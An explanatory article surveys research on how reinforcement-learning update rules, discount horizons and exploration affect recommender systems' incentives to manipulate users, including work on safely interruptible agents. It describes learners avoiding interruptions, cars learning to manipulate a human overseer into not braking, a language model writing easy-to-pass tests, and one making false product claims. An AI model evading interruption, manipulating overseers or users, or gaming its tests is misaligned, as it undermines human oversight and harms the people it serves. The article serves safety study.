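This invented example uses numbers chosen to make Q-learning and Sarsa disagree. A recommender makes two recommendations per visit. The first can be provocative or neutral, and earns 0 either way. If it is provocative, the user becomes agitated. Another provocative item then earns 3, and a neutral one earns −10 because the user leaves in disgust. If the first item is neutral, the user stays calm, and the rest of the visit earns 2 whatever the recommender shows. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The recommender makes 20% of its choices at random between the two items, so it shows the worse item 10% of the time.

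Q-learning values the agitated state at 3, the reward for the best item there. That is more than 2, so it learns to provoke the user. Sarsa includes the random mistakes:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1.7

This is less than 2, so Sarsa learns to leave the user calm. The user, the rewards and the discount factor are the same in both cases.

With an exploration rate of ε, Sarsa values the agitated state at 3 − 6.5ε, which is above 2 when ε is below 2/13, or about 15%. If a company cut exploration from 20% to 10% as its product matured, a Sarsa recommender would therefore learn to provoke people, even though the objective hadn't changed.

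Neither learner is making an error. While the random picks continue, including in the first recommendation, the Q-learning policy earns an average of 1.73 per visit and the Sarsa policy earns 1.97. If the engineers switch exploration off, the Q-learning policy earns 3 and the Sarsa policy 2. An evolution strategy would learn to provoke if its trial runs contained no random picks, and would learn not to if 20% of the picks were random.

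Sarsa is not always the safer choice. Suppose instead that agitated users click on almost anything, so an agitated user is worth 2 whatever item comes next, while a calm user is worth 3 after a well-chosen item and −10 after a bad one. Q-learning then leaves the user calm, while Sarsa provokes them. Which example is more realistic depends on whether influence makes people more or less sensitive to bad items. A reader whose tastes have narrowed may dislike a random article more than before, but a habitual scroller may hardly notice it.

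### Interruptions and whisky

The difference between these update rules matters for AI safety partly because people need to be able to stop a robot without teaching it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

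Orseau and Armstrong began by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy and not as an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, a separate interruption policy chooses the actions. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions, no matter how it was interrupted during training. They proved that Q-learning has this property, provided that the interruptions let the learner keep trying every action in every state. They also proved that Sarsa doesn't have it.

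Their proof for Sarsa uses an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and two options. It can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or pass through a second state and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2 if nobody intervenes. If someone interrupts it in the second state at least half the time, forcing an action that earns nothing, the second option is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays where it is. Q-learning still learns a value of 2, because the "max" in its update uses the best action in the second state instead of the forced one.

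Orseau and Armstrong also found a simple fix, "Safe Sarsa", in which the update draws the next action from the learner's own policy even when an interruption has forced a different one. They left open whether methods that search directly over policies could be fixed in the same way.

In the interruption problem, the designers want the learner to ignore changes to its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which the learner should take such changes into account. An agent crosses a small grid to reach gold worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. The agent then moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold, so it scores higher if it walks around the flask.

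Leike and colleagues expected off-policy learners to do badly here because they look for the best policy assuming they will be able to follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, even though the agent can no longer do so. The researchers tested this with Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning with several improvements. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to avoid it when they replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update.

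Two details of their setup complicate the explanation. Rainbow normally adds up several actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate, but Leike and colleagues turned this feature off. With three rewards instead of one, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards reflected the random steps it had taken. In a separate test with interruptions, Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only because a small code change made it update its estimate for the action the environment executed instead of the one Rainbow proposed. Choices that look like minor implementation details can therefore determine which consequences a learner takes into account.

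### When executed actions differ from chosen ones

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain these results. They extended the usual model of a decision process with a rule that determines which action the environment executes, given the agent's policy and the current state. The rule can represent a human override, worn-out motors, exploration noise or the effects of whisky. The "virtual" policy is the one the agent has chosen, and the "empirical" policy describes the actions that result.

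In an ordinary decision process, several criteria for a good policy favor the same policies, so it makes no difference which one a learning algorithm is built on. They no longer favor the same policies when the action executed can differ from the action the policy chose. Langlois and Everitt call these criteria objectives, although all their learners receive the same rewards.

Reward maximisation means finding the policy that collects the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies try to find this policy directly. They score each policy by what happened when it was run, so the scores reflect every modification, whatever its cause.

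Bellman optimality, the criterion behind Q-learning, defines the value of an action by the best action that could follow it:

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states. The best policy takes the action with the highest value. The rule that modifies actions appears nowhere in this equation. Its solution is therefore the best policy for a world without modifications, even if all the training data come from a world that has them. The proof takes two lines, but Langlois and Everitt count it among their more significant results, since it extends what was known about Q-learning and interruptions to modifications of any kind.

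The third criterion, policy value, defines the value of an action by what follows if the agent carries on with its current policy:

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the equation behind Sarsa, and it has two readings. If a′ is the action that the policy would choose, the result is the virtual policy value. If a′ is the action that the environment executes, it is the empirical policy value. In an ordinary decision process the two are equal. Langlois and Everitt turned each reading into an algorithm:

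| Learner | Type | Next action used in the update | Accounts for changes to later actions | Accounts for changes to the current action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The one with the highest estimate | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | The one the policy would choose | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | The one executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | None; they score whole episodes | Yes | Yes |

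Virtual Sarsa, which uses essentially the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they differ from Q-learning and from each other. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a learner will adapt to modified actions just from knowing that it is on-policy.

Empirical Sarsa estimates an action's value from what happens after the environment executes it, including any later interference. But when it chooses an action, it takes the one with the highest estimate without accounting for the chance that the environment might not carry it out.

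In a one-step experiment, an agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment is more likely to execute actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1, but the environment mostly executed the other two, and the agents averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy gave the worst action a probability of 0.65, which led the environment to execute the best one most often, and it averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt say that its behaviour differs from that of every algorithm they analysed, and they leave an exact description of it to later work. This gap matters because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods related to REINFORCE to train language models on human feedback.

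The theory is firmer for the other learners. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the values for the unmodified world if the environment keeps executing every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa does the same if, in addition, its policy gradually stops exploring. Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if its criterion has a solution, which isn't guaranteed. In their counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy chooses action 3 every time, the environment executes action 2 instead. Action 3 looks best as long as the policy sometimes chooses another action, but looks bad once the policy always chooses it, so no policy consistently chooses the action that its own estimates rank highest.

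The stronger version of the claim that learning algorithms matter therefore has good support for modified actions. More data or training time would not remove the difference between Q-learning and reward maximisation.

### The Whisky-Gold experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested their four learners on a smaller version of the whisky problem, with a grid four cells wide and two high. After the agent drinks, the environment replaces its chosen action 90% of the time. The replacement is down or left with a probability of 40% each, and up or right with 10% each, which tends to push the agent away from the gold. They added this bias because purely random steps do little to hinder the agent on such a small grid. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99.

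Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. If the behaviour depended on whether the learner was on-policy or off-policy, Virtual Sarsa should have avoided the whisky like the other on-policy learners. The paper's main text and appendix differ on the number of runs per learner (15 or 10) and their length (100 million or 10 million steps), but the appendix reports that all runs of the same learner ended with the same behaviour.

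The result also depends on which action the learner records. In this experiment it recorded the action that the environment executed. If it had recorded its own choice, the drunken stumbling would have been part of the environment's response to that choice, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would have learned to avoid the flask. Langlois and Everitt point out that this alternative exists only when the modification of the action depends on what the policy does in the current state, and not on what it would do in other states.

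Other tests included human oversight. The learners that account for modifications adapted to it, while the others behaved as if it were absent.

### From modified actions to changed opinions

Q-learning can still teach a recommender to manipulate people, even though it gives the system no reason to avoid interruptions. An interruption modifies the system's action, whereas a user's opinion is part of the state of the environment. The recommender chooses a post, the user sees it, and it may then change the user's opinion. Bellman optimality gives full credit for such changes of state.

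In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, Q-learning consistently learned to polarise readers. Early recommendations shifted the readers' opinions, and later ones succeeded more often because they matched the new opinions. The theory predicts this result, because Q-learning takes into account how its actions affect the reader, even though it ignores what might go wrong with its own later actions.

Sarsa would not remove this incentive either. In an ordinary decision process, Q-learning and Sarsa converge to the same optimal policy if exploration fades slowly enough for the learner to keep trying every action. An evolution strategy also searches for that policy, although it can get stuck on a worse one. If the optimal policy includes polarising readers, all three methods tend towards doing so. They can permanently learn different policies when exploration never stops, as in the constructed example,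 but which method polarises readers more can vary from case to case.

The interruption results do apply to people who override the system. For example, a moderator might replace some of a recommender's posts and become more or less strict depending on what the recommender shows. If the training data record the posts that users actually saw, and the moderator affects nothing else, Q-learning gives no credit for making the moderator more lenient, but empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies can give such credit. If the data instead record the recommender's original proposals, the moderator becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning can give this credit too.

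Overrides can also reach a learner indirectly. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which also slows Bob's car behind him. Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car can therefore learn to accept a small penalty for following too closely, because it then arrives sooner. The cars have in effect manipulated Adam into not braking.

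The example is hypothetical, but El Mhamdi and colleagues support it with a proof. When several Q-learners each track only the value of their own actions, interruptions of one can change what another learns. Bob's car learns from Adam's braking as it would from any other event on the road. The researchers propose telling every learner when any of them has been interrupted, and dropping those steps from the training data. This doesn't help with a recommender's ordinary users, who affect the system by clicking or not clicking rather than by interrupting it, and dropping their reactions would leave the system nothing to learn from.

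The update rule might matter for ordinary users because the convergence results assume that the learner sees the whole state, but a recommender sees clicks, not opinions. Suppose that in the constructed example the system's record of an agitated user looks exactly like its record of a calm one. Q-learning then adds the same estimate of later reward to both possible first items, so the provocative item gets no special credit for agitating the user. An evolution strategy compares total rewards, so it can still favour provocation. A learner that adds up several actual rewards, like the standard version of Rainbow, can also pick up some of the effect.

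A company shouldn't rely on poor records for protection, though. Later clicks usually reveal something about the changed opinion, and correlations can mislead a learner even when its records omit the relevant history. In the prisoner's dilemma test, for instance, Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes kept cooperating even though its estimates didn't depend on its previous move.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could choose a learning algorithm whose assumptions make it ignore some feature of the world. Q-learning ignores interference with its actions because its update assumes there is none. To hide the incentive to change users' opinions from an algorithm in the same way, a designer would need an update that assumes users stay the same. Q-learning and Sarsa both include the value of the next state in their updates, so neither makes that assumption unless the discount factor γ is 0.

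### Recent comparisons

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare on-policy and off-policy training by how much the resulting systems influence their users. The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans would suit such a comparison because it already tests whether a policy exploits its influence. Replacing Q-learning with Sarsa or an evolution strategy would leave the reward and the readers unchanged. If the argument above is right, all three algorithms should learn to polarise readers when exploration fades, and any lasting difference between them should appear only when exploration continues.

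The closest recent comparison is in *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), which trained e-commerce recommenders with Sarsa and Q-learning. Q-learning had a higher play rate, a measure of engagement, but also recommended significantly larger sets of items, and the paper calls for more work on whether this affects user satisfaction. Engagement could have risen because the recommendations were better or because the users changed, so the result gives little evidence about influence on users.

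Studies of language models come closer to testing manipulation, but they don't isolate the effect of the update rule. *RLHS* (2025) reports that a model trained on immediate feedback with PPO, an on-policy method, earned higher satisfaction ratings while its true usefulness to users fell. The model also made false claims about products, such as that one had 8K resolution. Feedback that accounted for simulated later outcomes made the model more truthful. Because the feedback changed but the model was still trained with reinforcement learning, this result is evidence more about the objective than about the learning algorithm.

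*BiasGRPO* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on a fixed set of preferences collected in advance, is less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than reinforcement learning. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains on answers that the model generates itself and scores them with a separate reward model. The two methods differ in their data and their source of reward as well as in their updates, and any of these could account for a difference in how the trained models treat people.

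## The discount horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. They were trying to reconcile two views. Some researchers have recommended keeping recommenders myopic because Q-learning and Sarsa ignore later rewards when γ is 0, so lowering γ looks like the simplest way to stop a learner from gaining reward by changing people. Others have found cases where a myopic system influences people and a longer horizon would stop it.

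A developer can limit the horizon with a hard cutoff, after which reward is ignored, or more gradually with a discount factor. Carroll and colleagues mostly use a cutoff. A discount factor of γ acts roughly like a cutoff at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is two steps for γ = 0.5 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

### The conspiracy example

In their main example, an AI system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob strongly opposes seeing them at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. Doing nothing has a reward of 0 while Bob holds his original views, and lets him return to those views if he has become a conspiracy theorist.

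| Steps that count | Conspiracies at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |

If only one step counts, the system does better to leave Bob alone. With two steps it makes no difference, and from three steps on the system gains by converting him. Over an endless run with a discount factor, the total for converting him is

−100 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ)

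which is positive when γ is above 1/2.

More generally, suppose that influence loses c clicks once and then gains g clicks at every later step, both compared with doing nothing. Influence increases the discounted total whenever γ is greater than c/(c + g). A low discount factor therefore protects well against influence only when the initial loss is large relative to the later gains. If the loss is 1 click and the gain is 9 clicks per step, influence increases the total at any γ above 0.1. A delay before the gains begin raises the threshold. If Bob's conversion took ten steps to produce a gain, with no further gain or loss in between, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.835.

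The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. Suppose a user sees 30 recommendations a day. With γ = 0.9 per recommendation, a click at the same time tomorrow has a weight of about 0.04, but with γ = 0.9 per day it has a weight of 0.9.

These totals assume that Bob scores each step with the views he holds at that moment. Recommenders usually work this way, because users click based on the views they hold when they see an item. If Bob gave his scores after the exposure had changed him, the first exposure would earn +100, and even a system with a horizon of one step would convert him. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human preferences resembles this second case, since people compare answers after reading them.

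A long horizon can even favour influence that the person never wants. In another of their examples, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts the person in a state of mind where they score everything 20 points higher, so doing nothing gets 25 and influence gets 20. In both states, the person prefers the system to do nothing. But a system that always influences them receives 0 on the first step and 20 on each later step, while one that always does nothing receives 5 per step. Constant influence therefore gives the higher discounted total at any discount factor above 1/4.

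Shortening the horizon also removes influence that people might welcome. Carroll and colleagues retell the story of Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired (−100) but wants once she has more energy (+100). Doing nothing earns 10 while she is tired, so the trainer nudges her only if its discount factor is above 0.55. Any discount factor low enough to prevent the influence on Bob also prevents the nudge to Diana. They use the two stories to argue that we can't tell from the structure of the rewards which kinds of influence are acceptable.

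### Time to influence, and time to profit

Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon lets a system learn slower kinds of influence and leaves the faster ones available. If teaching someone a difficult idea or changing what they like takes at least N steps, a system trained in episodes shorter than N steps never does it during training.

This effect is probably weaker on a live service, where users keep coming back whatever horizon the engineers have chosen. A slow change can still happen if every step brings an immediate reward. A myopic recommender might show a viewer slightly more extreme videos each week because each one gets more clicks that day, and over time this could change the viewer a lot. But it would not learn to give up clicks now to change the viewer.

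Influence that does cost something needs time to repay the cost, as in Bob's case, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this. Their Theorem 1 covers situations that meet these conditions:

- The person has two possible states of mind and starts in the first.
- The number of possible situations is finite, and each action has a certain outcome.
- One particular action, in a situation that the system can reach, moves the person to the second state of mind, and nothing moves them back.

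The theorem compares average rewards per step over an endless run, with each step scored by the person as they are at the time. If some policy earns a higher average after the change than any policy can earn without it, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the change.

The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps and losing a fixed amount of reward, while the gain afterward keeps growing for as long as the horizon lasts. For example, if the change loses 1,000 clicks and then gains a tenth of a click per step, it takes 10,000 steps to make up the loss.

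The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, and, like a causal influence diagram, it covers only optimal policies. It doesn't strictly cover Bob either, since he recovers when the system leaves him alone. The same reasoning applies to him only because the system can keep exposing him to conspiracies at a profit. The theorem also assumes that outcomes are certain and changes are irreversible, which are strong assumptions to make about people. The condition on average rewards is much easier to meet, though, because a service would rarely earn exactly the same from every version of a user.

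### Clickbait

Some influence increases reward at first and does harm later. Clickbait initially gets more engagement than ordinary news, but it leaves users disappointed with the service and less engaged afterwards. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait because the later loss doesn't count, while one with a longer horizon includes that loss and chooses news. A longer horizon prevents the harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, so it would not help a user who is miserable but keeps clicking.

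Clickbait and conspiracies therefore pull the choice of γ in opposite directions. Suppose (these figures are invented) that news earns 1 per step, while clickbait earns 2 once and cuts later earnings to 0.5 per step. Clickbait then pays if

2 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ)

which is true when γ is below 2/3. Converting Bob pays when γ is above 1/2. A service that could do both would have an incentive for at least one of them at every discount factor, and between 1/2 and 2/3 it would have an incentive for both.

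Other figures would leave a safe range of discount factors. If clickbait earned only 1.5 and the user then left for good, clickbait would yield a higher return only at discount factors below 1/3, and any factor between 1/3 and 1/2 would avoid both problems. But to find that range, a company would need to know in advance how much each kind of influence would gain and lose.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its tests supported the idea. They warn that the same change might let a system discover how to make users addicted, a strategy that takes longer to learn and brings reward later. They call this case hypothetical and say it's still unknown whether real recommenders with long horizons find such strategies.

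A hard cutoff can mean two things. It can mark the end of an episode, in which case the system shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because no later step remains in which the user's disappointment could reduce its reward. It can also be a planning depth that moves forward with the user, so that there is never a last step. A system that always plans two or more steps ahead then keeps showing news.

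The effect of the horizon can also reverse more than once. In one of their worked examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Committing to influence the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a cutoff at one step, the system has no time to influence the person. With a cutoff of two to five steps it could, but it would earn less than by doing nothing. Influence earns more for cutoffs from six to fifteen steps. From sixteen on, doing nothing is better again, because the rewards from influence keep falling and erase its earlier lead. An engineer who tested cutoffs of 5 and 20 would find no influence at either and might wrongly conclude that everything in between was safe.

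Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence is optimal exactly when the cutoff is odd. This alternation happens because the cutoff is abrupt. With a discount factor instead, the best choice in the same example changes at most once as γ rises.

### Myopic recommenders with long-term metrics

Many recommenders pick the item with the highest predicted score. That score may be a long-term metric, such as how long the user will keep watching in this session, so these systems may be less myopic than they look. Carroll and colleagues say YouTube used this metric in 2016. They argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results can produce the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session.

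An invented variant of the earlier two-recommendation example shows how. Each visit now consists of two videos, ordinary or provocative, and a provocative first video again agitates a calm user. The minutes that users watch depend on their mood:

| User's mood | Ordinary video | Provocative video |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 2 |
| Agitated | 1 | 12 |

At first the recommender shows ordinary videos, apart from a few random picks. Visits that begin with an ordinary video last 5 + 5 = 10 minutes. Visits that begin with a provocative one usually last 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, because the next video is usually ordinary. The company trains a model to predict the remaining minutes in the visit, and the model correctly favours ordinary videos for calm users. But in the same data, agitated users watch far more of a second video when it is provocative than when it is ordinary, so the updated recommender starts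 showing them a second provocative video.

In the next round of data, visits that begin with a provocative video therefore last 2 + 12 = 14 minutes, which is more than 10. After the second retraining, the recommender agitates every user on arrival. It never planned ahead; it only picked the item with the highest prediction. A recommender that predicted the minutes for the current video alone would have compared 5 with 2 and kept showing ordinary videos first.

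In reinforcement learning, this procedure is called policy iteration. Training the model on data from the current recommender is policy evaluation, because it estimates the value of each item if the current policy continues. Picking the item with the highest estimate is policy improvement. Repeating the two steps leads to the optimal policy for the long-term metric. Unlike population-based training, this procedure only requires retraining a single recommender, without an outer loop that compares several learners.

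The equivalence depends on several assumptions:

- The predictions have to be accurate enough, including for items that the system rarely shows.
- Users and content must not change too much for other reasons between rounds.
- Each retraining has to use data from the latest version of the recommender.
- The system has to show the item with the highest prediction, whereas real services also filter items and rerank them for variety.

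Carroll and colleagues say that their model oversimplifies the process, and that nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken real systems' ability to influence people. The argument also implies that a system's horizon is no longer than the longest one in its metrics. Under this argument, training a recommender on session length gives it no incentive to agitate someone today in order to bring them back next week, but training it to predict whether users will still be active in a month might.

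### Simulations of the horizon

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* comes closest to a controlled test of the horizon. It trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one with the same algorithm (PPO), simulated users and engagement score.

Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the preferences start out clustered around 130°. At every step the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content, and the user picks an item from that mix, usually one close to their preference. Users then drift towards preferences they expect the service to satisfy more easily, while trying not to lose too much of what they enjoy now. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, which makes them easier to please, so a recommender can gain by moving them there.

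The paper also trained both recommenders on a second objective. This one added two scores to engagement: how much users would have valued their chosen items under their initial preferences, and how much under the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender, which the paper treats as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The results are totals for each simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs:

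| Trained on | Horizon | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement | Long | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores | Myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| All three scores | Long | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With engagement as the objective, the longer horizon raised engagement by about 31%. But the items users ended up with had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The long-horizon recommender drove almost everyone's preferences to one region of the circle, and the myopic one pushed them in the same direction less strongly.

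This supports the modest version of the claim about learning algorithms, since the horizon made a large difference while the engagement score stayed the same. It gives weaker support to using myopia as a safeguard, because the myopic recommender still shifted users' preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. The researchers also chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that not all real settings will have that property. The simulation can't show how often the effect would occur elsewhere.

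In the lower half of the table, where the objective gave value to preferences that the recommender had not shaped, the longer horizon did better on both measures of safety. This complicates the usual advice to keep systems myopic. A myopic system can't account for the effect of today's choice on next week's preferences, even when its objective gives it a reason to. In this simulation, whether a longer horizon helped or harmed users depended on the objective.

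Kasirzadeh and Evans show in more detail what a long-horizon policy can look like, but their experiment does not isolate the horizon. They trained a Q-learner on five simulated readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and then tested it on each reader in 10,000 sessions. With the left-wing readers, the trained policy went through three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles and used the clicks to work out what kind of reader it had.
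2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these readers rarely clicked on but which hardened their left-wing views.
3. After that, it mostly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

The policy exploited its influence on every reader except the centrist. The second stage makes sense only if later clicks count.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with two others. One recommended articles at random. The other followed a fixed rule that the researchers wrote by hand: it recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. The comparison shows how much the trained policy gained over a reasonable baseline, but it can't show how much of the behaviour came from the horizon, because neither alternative is a Q-learner with a lower discount factor. The baseline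 also polarises readers by accident, since its random articles include some from the opposing side.

Rerunning the Q-learner with γ = 0 would affect both polarisation and the harmless first stage of the policy, which also gives up clicks for later gain by using recommendations to find out what the reader likes. To separate the two effects, one could train the learner at several discount factors, each time with and without the rule that makes readers harden their views. If the policies trained with and without the rule differed at high γ but not at low γ, the horizon would be responsible for the manipulation as well as for the early exploration.

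### Myopic training with approval

Shortening the horizon removes useful foresight as well as the unwanted kind. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping some of the useful foresight by training the system to maximise only its immediate reward, but including in that reward an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea for the future.

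In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first step also got credit for success in the second, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the overseer's approval of the tests replaced the credit for later success, and the model did not learn to write easy tests.

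The experiment concerns code, so it applies to influence over people only by analogy. In both cases, a system uses an early action to make later success easier. MONA also changes both the learner, by cutting the credit for later success, and the reward, by adding approval. A difference between the two versions of the model can be attributed to the horizon only to the extent that it would remain if both received the same approval score.

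For a recommender, the approach would mean asking an overseer whether each recommendation was good for the user in the long run. The overseer would then have the difficult task of recognising manipulation in its early stages. For example, a single right-wing article shown to a left-wing reader might look like an attempt to broaden their views.

### What kind of setting is the horizon?

If the discount factor belongs to the objective, the horizon experiments show only that a system trained to value later clicks behaves differently from one that isn't, not that the learning algorithm matters. Carroll and colleagues treat the horizon as something designers can adjust separately from the objective, but they also list "myopic reward" as one of eight possible objectives.

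The recommender comparison with PPO fits well with the view that the learning algorithm helps decide whether a system learns to manipulate people. Both systems had the same measure of engagement, and the researchers judged both by their total engagement over the whole run. One learner gave its actions no credit for most of that total. Nobody could have predicted the difference between 5.71 and 7.49, or what happened to the users' preferences, from the performance measure alone.

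The retrained recommender is harder to classify. Changing its training target from minutes watched in one video to minutes watched in the session changes the performance measure, which is a change of objective by the usual definition. But the long-horizon behaviour in the example appeared only after the second retraining, with the target unchanged, and retraining is part of the learning procedure. An auditor who checked the code might find a discount factor of 0, or none at all, even though the system had learned to agitate its users to increase watch time on the second video. To find the real horizon, the auditor would also need to know what the model predicts and how often the company retrains it on its own results.

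## Exploration and the data a learner sees

Even with a long horizon, a learner can credit an action with later clicks only if its data contain both the action and the clicks that followed. Suppose a recommender uses Q-learning with a table of values and has never shown a sceptical reader a conspiracy video. Its estimate of the value of doing so is still the initial number its engineers set. A neural network can estimate the value from similar cases, but the estimate may be too high or too low.

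A system may not learn a kind of influence even if it would increase the system's reward. The system may never try it. It may try it, but the reward may come so late, or vary so much between users, that the learner can't connect it to the influence. Or the learner may train on a fixed log from an older system, which may not include that kind of influence.

### A five-step sequence

In a hypothetical example, a recommender must make five particular recommendations in a row to influence a user, and gets no extra reward until the last. If it explores at random and chooses each required step with a probability of 1%, its chance of completing the sequence is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A system pretrained on other data might already take each step with a probability of 20%, so its chance would be 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about three in ten thousand.

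How often a one-in-ten-billion sequence appears depends on the size of the service. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, who typically see about 400 videos a day. That makes about 32 billion separate runs of five videos a day. On such a platform, the random explorer would produce the sequence about three times a day, and the pretrained system about ten million times.

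A learner would learn very little from three examples a day. Suppose the sequence adds one click per user over the next month, while users' monthly clicks vary with a standard deviation of 100. Measuring the gain with a standard error of half a click requires 40,000 users who have been through the sequence. The random explorer would need about 34 years to put that many users through it, while the pretrained system would need less than six minutes, plus the month's wait for the clicks.

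A longer delay between an action and its payoff adds noise, because more of the user's other experiences come in between. Engineers often reduce this noise with a discount factor. Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, want to maximise total reward without discounting, but they train with γ = 0.9 to make their estimates less variable. This gives a click 20 steps later a weight of only 0.12. A setting chosen for statistical reasons can therefore also limit which kinds of influence the learner credits.

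The figure of one in ten billion also applies only if the learner has to see the whole sequence at once. If users reach the intermediate stages for other reasons, such as what their friends send them, the learner can learn each step separately. It then needs about 100 random tries per step, or 500 in all, to see every step once.

### Hidden incentives and undiscovered ones

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa avoid this problem by assuming that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often. A very rare sequence doesn't violate this assumption, because even an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per attempt keeps happening in an endless run. But at one attempt per second, such an event would take 317 years on average to happen for the first time.

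Occasional random choices no longer guarantee full exploration when something can modify the system's actions, as Langlois and Everitt note. If a moderator blocks every conspiracy video that a recommender proposes, the learner gets no data on how users behave after watching one. It could start to learn this as soon as the moderator became less strict.

Missing data therefore protects users less reliably than an update rule that hides the incentive to manipulate them. More training, more users, more exploration or a pretrained starting point can remove the protection that comes from missing data, but none of these makes an update rule that ignores later clicks start to credit them.

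Lowering the exploration rate would slow discovery, though with Sarsa it can also make provoking users look more profitable, as in the constructed example.

Researchers could test whether missing data or the update rule is protecting users by adding the influencing sequence to the training data, using simulated users, and checking whether the learner adopts it. If it does, its earlier good behaviour was due to missing data. If it doesn't, the update rule may be hiding the incentive, or the model may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues gave the second explanation for their recommenders with less than about 60% accuracy.

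### What the logs cover

Companies have good reasons to train on logs instead of live experiments. Bai and colleagues point out that bad recommendations annoy users and may drive them away. Training a reinforcement learner entirely on a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023), many common off-policy methods struggle when they can't collect more data as the policy improves.

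*Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) warns that a learner may perform badly, and be overconfident, in situations where the log has little data. An action's absence from the log therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained system will avoid it. Q-learning's "max" picks the highest estimate, which may be high only by mistake. An offline learner can't correct that mistake by trying the action, as an online learner would.

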